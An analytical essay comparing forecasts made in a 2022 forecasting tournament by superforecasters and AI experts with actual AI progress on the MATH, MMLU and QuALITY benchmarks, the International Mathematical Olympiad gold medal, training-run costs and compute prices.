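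They may still explain why Hypermind's forecasters kept doing badly on MMLU. Someone who took part in both this contest and the tournament thought that Hypermind's participants were less well informed. They recalled that the site displayed the current record next to each question, which may have drawn inexperienced forecasters towards low numbers. They also wondered whether some of the 2023 forecasts had simply not been updated. Participants had little reason to correct each other, because they were competing for a fixed sum and sharing a good argument would help a rival. Lifland saw very little discussion on the question pages.

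At least one tournament participant cited the contest's first results, 50.3% on MATH against a predicted 12.7%, and wrote, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

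## Tournament forecasts of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores

Unlike the people who entered the 2021 contest, the tournament's forecasters could see by October 2022 how badly that contest's first forecasts had done. Both groups still expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to the actual results on the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Record in mid-2022 | Superforecasters' probability for the result | AI experts' probability for the result |
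|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3% | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | about 55% | 20.1% | 43.5% |

### The deadline for the scores

For each benchmark, forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach by 2024 and by 2030. Only the 2024 forecasts have outcomes so far.

The deadline for the benchmark questions was most likely the end of 2024. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post about the tournament's questions on computing, quotes a question about spending "by the end of 2024, 2030, 2050", and the benchmark questions used the first two of those years. Forecasters were therefore looking about 26 months ahead in their final answers. Mid-2025, sometimes given as the date of these outcomes, is the date by which all the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy report had resolved. That report also covers the International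 Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

### MATH

The AI experts' final median for the 2024 MATH record was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. The superforecasters' median was below 80%, and their 95th percentile was about 93%.

The superforecasters' figures come from a check that Steinhardt made in August 2023 for *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. Nobody knew the 2024 scores yet, so he used the Metaculus crowd's forecast as a stand-in because it had a year's more information. He looked up the probability the Metaculus crowd gave to the record exceeding each group's 95th percentile. If a group had placed its 95th percentile well, that probability should be about 5%.

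| Whose 95th percentile | Chance that MATH would exceed it | Chance that MMLU would exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no forecast for 2024 |

The Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance to a MATH score above 88.9%, a 25% chance to one above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance to one above 95%. The superforecasters' 95th percentile must therefore lie between 88.9% and 95%, and linear interpolation puts it at about 93%. Steinhardt also reported that the gap between the median and the 95th percentile was larger for the superforecasters than for the AI experts, whose gap was 15 points. The superforecasters' median was therefore below 80%, and probably below 78%.

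The AI experts were more confident than the superforecasters, predicting a narrower and higher range of scores. A narrow range usually makes a forecast more wrong when the result is a surprise, but the experts' range was high enough to make up for this. The Metaculus crowd thought the experts were less likely to be badly wrong.

Steinhardt still thought the experts' range was too narrow. His median for 2024 was almost the same as theirs, at 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%. A system that scores 97.5% makes half as many errors as one that scores 95%. He attributed the difference in ranges mainly to practice, since most novice forecasters make their ranges too narrow.

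The record at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to Barnett's Metaculus question. OpenAI's o1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, probably set this record. OpenAI reported about 95% for o1 in September 2024. The record was nearly 15 points above the AI experts' median, almost exactly at their 95th percentile, and slightly above the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

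It is also higher than the roughly 90% that a former Olympiad gold medallist scored. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the computer science undergraduates who tried the test scored between 40% and 90%. The blog also quotes a 2021 warning from MATH's creators that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Forecasters who had read this had some reason for caution, although Minerva's results had already weakened that case by the time the tournament closed.

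FRI's probabilities don't fit these percentiles well. If the result was 94.8%, the AI experts' percentiles imply about a 5% chance of a score at least that high, and the superforecasters' imply slightly less. FRI reports 21.4% for the experts and 9.3% for the superforecasters.

One possible explanation is that FRI averaged individual forecasters' probabilities. Suppose five experts put the chance of a score of at least 94.8% at 1%, 3%, 5%, 35% and 60%. The median is 5%, but the average is about 21%, because two of the five gave much higher probabilities than the rest. The other possibility is that FRI used a lower score than Metaculus did, perhaps because it excluded results on the 500-problem version of MATH. A score of about 90% would roughly fit both groups' percentiles. The AI experts' median would then be about 10 points too low instead of 15.

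### How the MATH forecasts changed

In the tournament's opening stage, superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%. It rose by nearly 40 points before the tournament ended.

The main reason was that they had missed Minerva. An upper limit of 55% would have looked generous to someone who believed the record was still 7%. It allowed the score to rise almost eightfold in two and a half years, and the 2021 contest's median forecast for June 2024 was only 31%. But Minerva had already scored 50.3%, so the limit left room for less than 5 points of progress.

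Steinhardt treated the first forecasts as evidence that the superforecasters' intuitions were wrong, though he allowed that some of them may have run out of time. His criticism seems fair, because people who saw only a 5% chance of a score above 55% by 2024 would presumably have thought it very unlikely that a system would reach 50% in the summer of 2022. But part of their mistake was that they didn't look up the current record, which is different from misjudging how fast the field will move.

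The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters'. Steinhardt suggested that the experts may have already heard about Minerva. If so, the early difference reflects who was following AI news more than who had the better theory of progress. Both groups knew about Minerva by the final stage, but the experts still gave the eventual MATH result more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters did, so knowledge of Minerva alone is unlikely to explain the later difference.

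The superforecasters responded to the evidence once they had it. Their final 95th percentile was more than 40 points above Minerva's score, so they accepted that another large jump was possible, but they thought a jump as large as the one that happened was improbable.

### MMLU

The superforecasters' 95th percentile for MMLU was about 90%. Steinhardt's check also implies this, because the Metaculus crowd's median was 90.2% and the crowd gave a 50% chance to a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The AI experts' 95th percentile was somewhat higher. The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians were both below the Metaculus median.

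OpenAI published GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed. That score was more than four-fifths of the way from the mid-2022 record of 67.5% to 90%. The best models, including o1, later passed 90%.

Most of the progress the forecasters failed to predict therefore came almost at once. GPT-4 already existed when the tournament closed, so most forecasters were partly guessing what a company had built but not yet announced. Good judgment about the pace of research would have helped only indirectly with that.

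The AI experts' 25% is a respectable forecast. If it means the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, the result was at about their 75th percentile, and a good forecaster should see one result in four that high or higher. On the same reading, the superforecasters' 7.2% puts the result at about their 93rd percentile.

Of the three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual result the least probability on MMLU, even though its score rose by only about half as many points as the MATH score. This may be because MMLU scores had risen more steadily, without a jump as surprising as Minerva's on MATH, so forecasters had less reason to widen their ranges.

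Forecasters may also have treated the best human performance as a rough ceiling. Planned Obsolescence estimates the expert level on MMLU at 89.8%, the score of someone who matched the top 5% of test-takers in every subject. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was almost the same. On MATH, their 95th percentile was slightly above the gold medallist's score. These two similarities are weak evidence, however. There is no particular reason for an AI system to stop at the expert level, since it can combine a pharmacist's knowledge with a lawyer's, while no single person performs at expert level on all 57 MMLU exams. The practical maximum is still below 100%, because some of the questions are faulty.

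### QuALITY

The QuALITY result was the least surprising of the three. AI experts gave it a 43.5% probability, which would put it only slightly above their median. Superforecasters gave it 20.1%, so it was in roughly the top fifth of the range they expected. FRI describes the scores on all three benchmarks as significantly higher than anticipated, but that is too strong for QuALITY when compared with the AI experts' forecasts.

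The QuALITY score is less certain than the MATH score because QuALITY results come in several forms. The Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) asked for the record at the start of 2025 on the harder questions, which most people had answered wrongly when they had little time to search the text. It resolved at 69.7.

SAT-style scoring gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts a third of a point for a wrong one, and gives nothing for a blank, so random guessing among four options averages zero. A system that answers every question and gets 77.3% right scores 77.3 − 22.7/3 = 69.7. The Metaculus result therefore corresponds to getting about 77% of the hard questions right. When QuALITY was new, the best model got 55% on the whole test, which is only 40 on this scale.

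The 36 forecasters in the Metaculus crowd expected too much progress. They had predicted a score of 80.6, equivalent to answering about 85% of the hard questions correctly. The error is odd because, unlike the tournament's participants, they could keep changing their forecasts after GPT-4 came out, and by 2024 it was clear that language models read long texts well.

A likely explanation is that few developers were still testing their new models on QuALITY, because by then they had newer tests to report. If so, the official record was lower than the best models could have achieved. The QuALITY forecasts would then look more accurate than they were, since a higher score would have been further from what both groups expected. This would be true whether the tournament used plain accuracy or the SAT-style score.

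### The averages of 9.7% and 24.6%

FRI's averages combine the three benchmarks with the question about the Olympiad.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Total | 38.9 | 98.5 |
| Total divided by four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Without the Olympiad question, the four-question averages would rise to 12.2% and 30.0%. Without QuALITY, which supplies more than half of the superforecasters' total, they would fall to 6.3% and 18.3%. The headline figures therefore depend a good deal on QuALITY, the benchmark whose record is the least reliable measure of progress.

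The comparison between the groups depends less on which questions are included than the averages do. On each of the four questions, AI experts assigned the actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did, so they stay ahead whichever questions are included, though the size of their lead varies.

The 9.7% figure doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. Four results provide only limited evidence about calibration, and how much they provide depends on how closely the results were related.

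All four results fell in the top 20.1% of the superforecasters' probability distributions and the top 43.5% of the AI experts'. If each group's forecasts were well calibrated and the four questions were independent, the chance of four results that high would be 0.201⁴, or about 1 in 600, for the superforecasters and 0.435⁴, or about 1 in 28, for the experts. If the forecasts were well calibrated but a single development, such as unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, decided all four results, the chance would be about 1 in 5 for the superforecasters and nearly 1 in 2 for the experts.

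The four results were closely related, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. If so, the AI experts could have been well calibrated and a little unlucky. The superforecasters' record is harder to explain by bad luck, but it could still come from one large mistake about language models rather than general overconfidence.

The small number of experts is another reason for caution. Hadshar reports that between five and nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one person could noticeably shift the experts' figures. In a group of five, one expert who gave a result a 10% probability instead of 60% would lower the group's average by 10 points, which is most of the gap between the two groups on MATH.

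## Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The result surprised the tournament's forecasters more than any of the three benchmark scores did. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and AI experts had given it 8.6%.

### Why the Olympiad looked harder than MATH

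The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. More than 100 countries take part, according to a description that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, and each sends up to six students. The students have 4.5 hours to work on three problems on each of two consecutive days. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

The score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year because the organisers award gold to roughly the top twelfth of contestants. According to *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, winning gold has recently meant solving four or five problems. The cut-off was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

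Olympiad contestants have to write proofs, whereas a model tested on MATH only has to give the right final answer. A much easier problem, invented here as an example, is to show that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. Someone who checked the first thousand cases would have good reason to believe it but would earn few points, if any. To prove it, a contestant could rewrite the expression as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6. Real Olympiad problems need several such ideas, and contestants don't know in advance which ones.

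Contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, and even gold medallists often leave one or two unsolved. The problems are also new each year, so a model finished before the contest can't have seen them in training, whereas MATH and its solutions had been public since 2021.

Proofs are also harder to grade. A computer can compare a final answer with an answer key, but in 2022 it took a skilled person to judge a proof written in ordinary language. Some researchers therefore worked on formal proofs, which are written in a kind of programming language so that software can check every step. But mathematicians had written far less in these languages than in English, so models had little text to learn from.

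### What forecasters expected in 2022

Tournament participants forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal. The medians usually quoted are 2030 for the AI experts and 2035 for the superforecasters, but these come from secondary accounts. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only the probabilities for 2025. It doesn't include the question's rules, though the Institute counts the July 2025 results as the gold medal.

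When the tournament closed, three Olympiads remained before the end of 2025. If the chance had been the same at each, the superforecasters' 2.3% would be about 0.8% per contest and the experts' 8.6% about 3%. Most forecasters presumably thought an AI was more likely to win gold in 2025 than in 2023, but the superforecasters still can't have given the 2025 contest much more than a 2% chance.

The 2.3% figure is probably less precise than it looks. If forecasters answered with the same five percentiles as on the benchmark questions, the earliest year they entered was their 5th percentile. FRI could then get a probability below 5% only by estimating the shape of each forecast before that year, or by averaging over people whose forecasts differed widely.

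Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already publicly given an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads up to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 16%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces both forecasts and dates Christiano's to February 2022, before Minerva. Eight months later, the tournament's AI experts were about as doubtful as Christiano had been, and the superforecasters were much more doubtful.

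Christiano first guessed that a gold medal was well over five years away. Within a week, he gave an earlier medal a higher probability after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs, although AI hadn't advanced in the meantime. He later called his first guess a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He also thought a wish to stay consistent with that guess had kept his final probability too low.

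Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal by the end of 2025 twice the probability that Christiano had (16% against 8%). If no AI had won gold by then, the result would have favoured Christiano's forecast by a ratio of only about 1.1 to one (92% against 84%). A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view of AI progress by about two to one, if the forecasts were good summaries of their views. Christiano doubted that they were. He wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much whatever the outcome.

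### Silver in 2024

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems then produced formal proofs. They solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others.

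The result was close to what Christiano had imagined in 2022. He had thought a conventional theorem-proving program had the best chance of winning gold, probably in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. He thought such a program might solve the easier problems, geometry and some kinds of algebra, and estimated that this would win gold in 10–20% of years. DeepMind's systems failed to solve two problems, both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, which he had thought especially hard for AI.

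By this point, the tournament's forecasts appeared to have greatly underestimated AI progress. An AI had scored within one point of gold, though with much more time than students get. Whatever happened in 2025, forecasters whose median date for a gold medal was a decade or more away had been wrong about the pace of the field.

### Gold in 2025

The 2025 contest took place on 15 and 16 July in Australia. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points, the minimum for gold. About 10% of the 630 contestants scored at least that, according to Newser's *Teens Outsmart AI at Math Olympiad—but Not by Much* (2025), and five students had perfect scores.

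Both companies used language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said its model was a general one, not built for the Olympiad, and had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. Google DeepMind used an advanced version of its Gemini model, also within the contest's time limit. Christiano had thought a language model very unlikely to solve the harder combinatorics problems, so the method was a surprise as well as the date.

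The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers independently, and they agreed on the scores. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday. The Olympiad's board had asked companies not to announce results until experts had verified them and the students had been recognised.

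Neither system solved problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112, while the obvious method of leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4,048. Contestants had to find an arrangement that uses 2,112 tiles and prove that none uses fewer.

The choice of problems probably helped the AI systems. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, cites difficulty ratings by the Olympiad coach Evan Chen. He rated problem 6 "brutal", a rating he had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. The other five were easy to medium by Olympiad standards. By one count from the same ratings, this was the first time in 20 years that so many problems had been that easy. A system that solves every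 easy and medium problem but no hard ones would score 35 points on such an exam. In a year with two hard problems it would score 28, which would have been just short of gold in 2024.

Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals were an incremental step, mainly in reliability, because AI systems could already solve problems of this difficulty. That is a fair description of progress between 2024 and 2025, but a weaker defense of the tournament's forecasters. They made their predictions in 2022, when the best system solved half of the MATH problems and nobody was asking it for proofs. Harder Olympiad problems might have delayed the gold medal by a year, but it would still have come well before either group's usual median forecast.

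### Whether the 2025 results met the rules

People who forecast "an AI gold medal" had several different events in mind. Many started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a goal that a group of researchers had set. It required formal proofs, the same time limits as students, and a system whose code was public before the contest began.

The 2025 results would have failed the original Grand Challenge because neither company submitted formal proofs. Most later forecasts dropped this requirement. Christiano accepted formal or informal proofs, and so did Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which covered only the 2025 contest. Christiano gave no partial credit, but this would not have changed a score of 35, which came from five complete solutions.

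Both companies said they had kept to the time limit, but outsiders couldn't see how much computing power the systems had used or how many attempts they had made. Christiano's rules allowed a system to write many proofs and choose one to submit, but not a company to run a hundred systems and report whichever did best. He said he would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest, and both announcements came within five days of the last exam. However, Wilkins (2025) reported in *AIs score top marks in mathematics* that some mathematicians were cautious because the companies had revealed so little about how the models worked.

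The results clearly fell short of the stricter rules on publication. OpenAI called its model experimental and said it would not release anything with the same mathematical ability for several months. Google DeepMind planned to give a version to selected testers first. Neither made its system open source. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was therefore still open in November 2025, with a median forecast of 28 August 2026. The site listed it beside *AI wins IOI gold medal* (qumeric, 2022), which covered the equivalent programming contest and had resolved in February 2025. Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on events for real money, based the outcome of its *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* on confirmation from the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, a trading firm that funds a prize for openly shared AI mathematicians.

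Later work makes it less likely that the gold medals depended on something only two companies had. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang reported gold-level results on the same problems with three models anyone could use: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Their method has a model draft a proof, check it for errors and revise it. This is weaker evidence than an attempt during the contest, because the researchers could refine their method after the problems were public, and GPT-5 came out in August, after the contest. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 existed before the contest, so they can't have seen the problems in training.

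A commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* objected to bets on the Olympiad for a related reason, arguing that a winning model would have trained on earlier contest problems very similar to the new ones. The commenter gave an AI without such training a 30–35% chance of winning gold by 2026. But human contestants also prepare with past papers, so forbidding this would have held the AI to a stricter standard than the students.

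FRI's decision to count the July 2025 results seems reasonable for a question about what AI can do. If the tournament had required an open-source system, the superforecasters' answer would look less wrong, but it would be no more accurate about what AI could do.

### Forecasts closer to the date

Forecasts rose a great deal after 2022. Manifold's page for a gold medal at any Olympiad up to 2025 shows a 30-point rise beside a comment linking to Google DeepMind's silver-medal result. Forecasts for the 2025 contest were at 77% some months before it. Two undated copies of the market show 69% with 142 traders and 52% with 216. The copy with more traders is presumably the later one, which would mean that traders became less confident as the contest approached.

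| Forecaster | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | Gold by the 2025 contest | 8% |
| Yudkowsky | By February 2022 | Gold by the 2025 contest | Above 16% |
| Superforecasters | October 2022 | Gold by 2025 | 2.3% |
| AI experts | October 2022 | Gold by 2025 | 8.6% |
| Manifold traders | Before the 2025 contest | Gold at the 2025 contest | 52% to 77% |
| Manifold traders | Before the 2025 result | Gold at any contest up to 2025 | 45% |

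The last row should be at least as high as the one above it, because a gold medal in 2025 is also a gold medal by 2025. But the last row's market depended on Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledging the result, and one trader argued that nobody could be more than 80% sure how two people would judge the result's fairness. The copies may also come from different days.

On Metaculus, 15 people forecast when a publicly available language model would win gold (*When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*). The median forecast was November 2025, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to August 2026. So shortly before the result, forecasters on both sites thought gold in 2025 was roughly as likely as not. They had much less to predict than the tournament's participants, because they already knew about the silver medal and about models that reason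 at length before answering.

### Perfect scores in 2026

At the next Olympiad, in Shanghai in July 2026, several AI systems scored 42 out of 42. Planned Obsolescence (2026) had predicted in January, with about 80% confidence, that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem that year. By the summer, AI systems were also resolving open questions in research mathematics.

In 2022, Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under contest conditions by 2025. None did by then, but one did the following year.

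## Forecasts of training cost, hardware price and efficiency

The AI systems that beat the forecasts on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad also cost much more to train than the tournament's forecasters had expected. In three questions, the forecasters predicted how much anyone would spend on computing power ("compute") for a single AI experiment, how cheap compute would become, and how much less of it a standard image-recognition task would need.

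The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the resolved questions gives no outcomes for training cost, hardware price or efficiency. AI companies rarely publish what a model cost to train, so the best evidence on cost is a series of estimates by Epoch AI, which vary with the method used. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that estimates based on cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those that spread the purchase price of the chips over their working life. The cost forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, so this difference in method is too small to explain the whole error.

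Only five or six AI specialists answered each of these questions, compared with 31 or 32 superforecasters, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Because that was too few to analyse separately, Hadshar pooled all the experts who answered, between 14 and 21 per question. About a third of these experts specialised in subjects such as nuclear weapons or climate change.

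### The cost of the largest training run

For the end of 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million, with a 5th percentile of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million.

The cost of a training run had probably already exceeded the superforecasters' median before the tournament closed. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* points out that Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4 in August 2022 at about $50 million. The final forecasts came two months later. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that year's largest training run at $61 million, which exceeded the experts' median too, a year before the deadline.

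The question counted unreleased models, including GPT-4, whose cost forecasters couldn't have looked up because OpenAI hadn't yet announced it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued in 2020 that the most expensive unreleased training run was probably two to eight times as large as the largest published one. Several forecasters thought that the largest published models had cost around $10 million. Multiplying that by Cotra's ratio gives $20–80 million, a range that includes GPT-4's cost. The forecasters' written reasons show little sign that they made this adjustment.

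| Period | What the estimate covers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 | $43–50 million |
| 2023 | Largest run of the year | $61 million |
| 2024 | All of OpenAI's final training runs | About $500 million in total |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million |
| To July 2026 | Costliest run in Epoch AI's database | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the 2024 figure, which covers several released models, including GPT-4.5, so the largest single run must have cost less than the total. If GPT-4.5 accounted for half of the total, it cost $250 million, about seven times the superforecasters' median. The result would be within their 95th percentile of $70 million only if OpenAI split the total across at least eight runs and no other company spent more than $70 million on a single run. The result was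 therefore very likely above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and probably far above it.

The 2025 estimate is for a single model, xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $490 million at a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the purchase price of the chips and the cost of electricity, gave the same answer. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which Epoch AI derived from xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement doesn't make that estimate more reliable.

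The latest figure for 2026 only covers the year up to July. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database and finds that the record, adjusted for inflation, has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. The database has cost estimates for only some models, and the newest models are the most likely to lack them, so the true record may be much higher.

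### What the forecasts implied for 2030

Hadshar calculated that superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply spending growth of 6.4% to 11% a year. The lower rate comes from their 5th percentiles for the two years and the higher rate from their 95th percentiles. Epoch AI's range, based on historical growth, was 34% to 91% a year. Over six years, spending would multiply by about 1.5 to 1.9 at the superforecasters' rates and by about 6 to 49 at Epoch AI's.

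| Yearly growth | Basis | Cost in 2030, starting from $35 million in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | Superforecasters, low | $51 million |
| 11% | Superforecasters, high | $65 million |
| 34% | Epoch AI in 2023, low | $0.2 billion |
| 91% | Epoch AI in 2023, high | $1.7 billion |
| 140% | Cottier and colleagues | $6.7 billion |

The last row uses a later estimate that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so even Epoch AI's 2023 range was too low. At 91% growth a year, a cost of $61 million in 2023 would have reached about $220 million in 2025, less than half of what Grok 4 seems to have cost.

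The first two rows make the superforecasters look slightly worse than they were, because the rates are averages over 26 years and the superforecasters expected much faster growth before 2030 than after. Their median forecast for 2030 was about $100 million, which implies growth of 19% a year until then. Their 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million.

That question covers the largest experiment up to the end of 2030, so the answer can only rise over the remaining four years. Grok 4 already cost nearly twice the superforecasters' 95th percentile. Their 95th percentile for 2050 works out at roughly $1 billion, which the largest runs would pass by 2027 on the trend that Cottier and colleagues measured.

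Some forecasts of inputs to AI have also been too high. Participants in an earlier Metaculus tournament overestimated how much computation AI developers would use. In August 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025, according to Fortune (2024). Epoch AI's cost estimates for single training runs are far lower. Amodei may have meant the whole cost of developing a model, which is much larger than the cost of the final run.

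None of the three questions covers total investment in AI. The tournament's closest question is about US spending on computer research and development, and it resolves in 2030.

### Why forecasters expected costs to stay low

Each team summarized its members' arguments. Forecasters disagreed mainly about where to start their estimates. People with low forecasts, including most of those near the median, took the cost of recent projects and multiplied it by a modest amount. People with high forecasts worked backwards from what companies could afford, or from the share of national income that governments had spent on projects such as the Moon landings.

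Starting from recent costs seemed reasonable because those costs appeared to have stopped rising. One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". It judged that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system from 2017, had cost about as much as Google's PaLM from 2022. GPT-4 had already ended the plateau when the team wrote this. The record for the most expensive run rises in steps, as the MATH record did, so a few years without a step are little help in predicting the size of the next one.

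Another team made the better argument that the reported trend could not last. A 2018 OpenAI analysis had reported that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The team calculated that an experiment on that trend would have cost at least $200 million in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million in 2020. By 2023 or 2024, the trend would have required $200 billion, more than the whole budget of the biggest technology companies.

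The team was right to reject this trend, but its argument did not support growth as slow as 6–11% a year, and a rate in between was plausible. Researchers had found by 2022 that the computation used for the most capable models doubled about every six months. Fortune reported two years later that this pace had held and that costs were roughly tripling each year. Costs rise more slowly than computation because chips keep getting cheaper.

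Companies have also been willing to spend more than the forecasters thought possible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. This covers running models for customers as well as training them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain $200 billion of hardware if current trends continue. That sum seemed absurd for 2024, although in this projection it would pay for a machine that can train many models.

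Several forecasters expected a shortage of text to hold spending down. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla had shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team concluded that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would run out of data, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. But the Chinchilla result was about how to divide a given amount of computation between a bigger model and more text, so a company could follow it and still spend as much as before. One forecaster doubted that the shortage would last, because developers could use other material, such as video. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later described finding enough data for much larger runs as a challenge that developers should be able to overcome with video, images and AI-generated text.

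The argument about spending cuts depended the most on conditions in 2022. Technology shares had fallen sharply that year, and one team noted cuts at Meta and Google and wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. The cuts didn't last. By late 2024 Microsoft's capital spending had reached $20 billion in a single quarter and Google's $13 billion, according to Digital Trends, and Meta was spending as much each quarter as it had in a whole year until 2017. These totals cover more than AI, but much of the money went into AI computing.

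Some forecasters thought that cheaper chips and better algorithms would let developers build more capable models without spending more. Developers instead used the savings to train with more computation. Other forecasters pointed out that nobody likes to run an experiment for longer than a few months, which might limit the cost of training. This limits the cost on any one set of chips, but a company can buy more. Training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, which 100,000 chips could complete in about 100 days.

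A team suggested that total spending might grow a lot while each experiment stayed small, and this reason for low forecasts has held up fairly well. OpenAI's final training runs made up only about a tenth of the $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. The rest went on trying out ideas, generating data and other research. The share for final runs was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Although single runs were a small part of the total, they still cost many times what the superforecasters predicted.

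### How discussion changed the experts' forecasts

At the start of the tournament, the experts forecast a much higher cost for the largest experiment than the superforecasters did. After the two groups debated the question, the experts lowered their forecasts considerably and the superforecasters raised theirs a little. The actual cost was above both groups' final medians, so the experts' revision made their forecasts less accurate.

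This is limited but direct evidence of what the discussions achieved. On MATH, superforecasters had improved their forecasts mainly by learning about Minerva. On training cost, nobody could look up the largest unreleased training run, so participants had to weigh arguments, and the arguments for low spending were detailed, numerous and mostly wrong. The experts were also outnumbered, and one superforecaster suspected that this had pressured them to give way.

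Another explanation is that different people answered at each stage. Experts dropped out more often than superforecasters, and with 14 to 21 experts, a few departures could shift their median without anyone changing their mind. This is a weaker explanation for the superforecasters' small upward revision because more of them stayed.

### The price of computing power

For the second question, participants predicted the lowest price of one gigaflops (a billion arithmetic operations per second) on a widely used processor. They gave prices in 2021 dollars for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

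Hadshar converted the answers into operations per dollar over a chip's working life to compare them with other estimates. For example, if a chip costs $10,000 and performs 100 trillion operations per second, or 100,000 gigaflops, each gigaflops costs 10 cents. If the chip runs continuously for three years, about 95 million seconds, it performs 9.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.95 quintillion for each dollar of its price (a quintillion is 10¹⁸).

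| Source | Date of the figure | Quintillions of operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | End of 2024 | 0.7 |
| Superforecasters, 90% range | End of 2024 | 0.36 to 1.5 |
| Cotra, 2020 forecast | 2025 | 0.4 |
| Cotra, 2022 forecast | 2025 | 3.8 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2023 | 4.2 |

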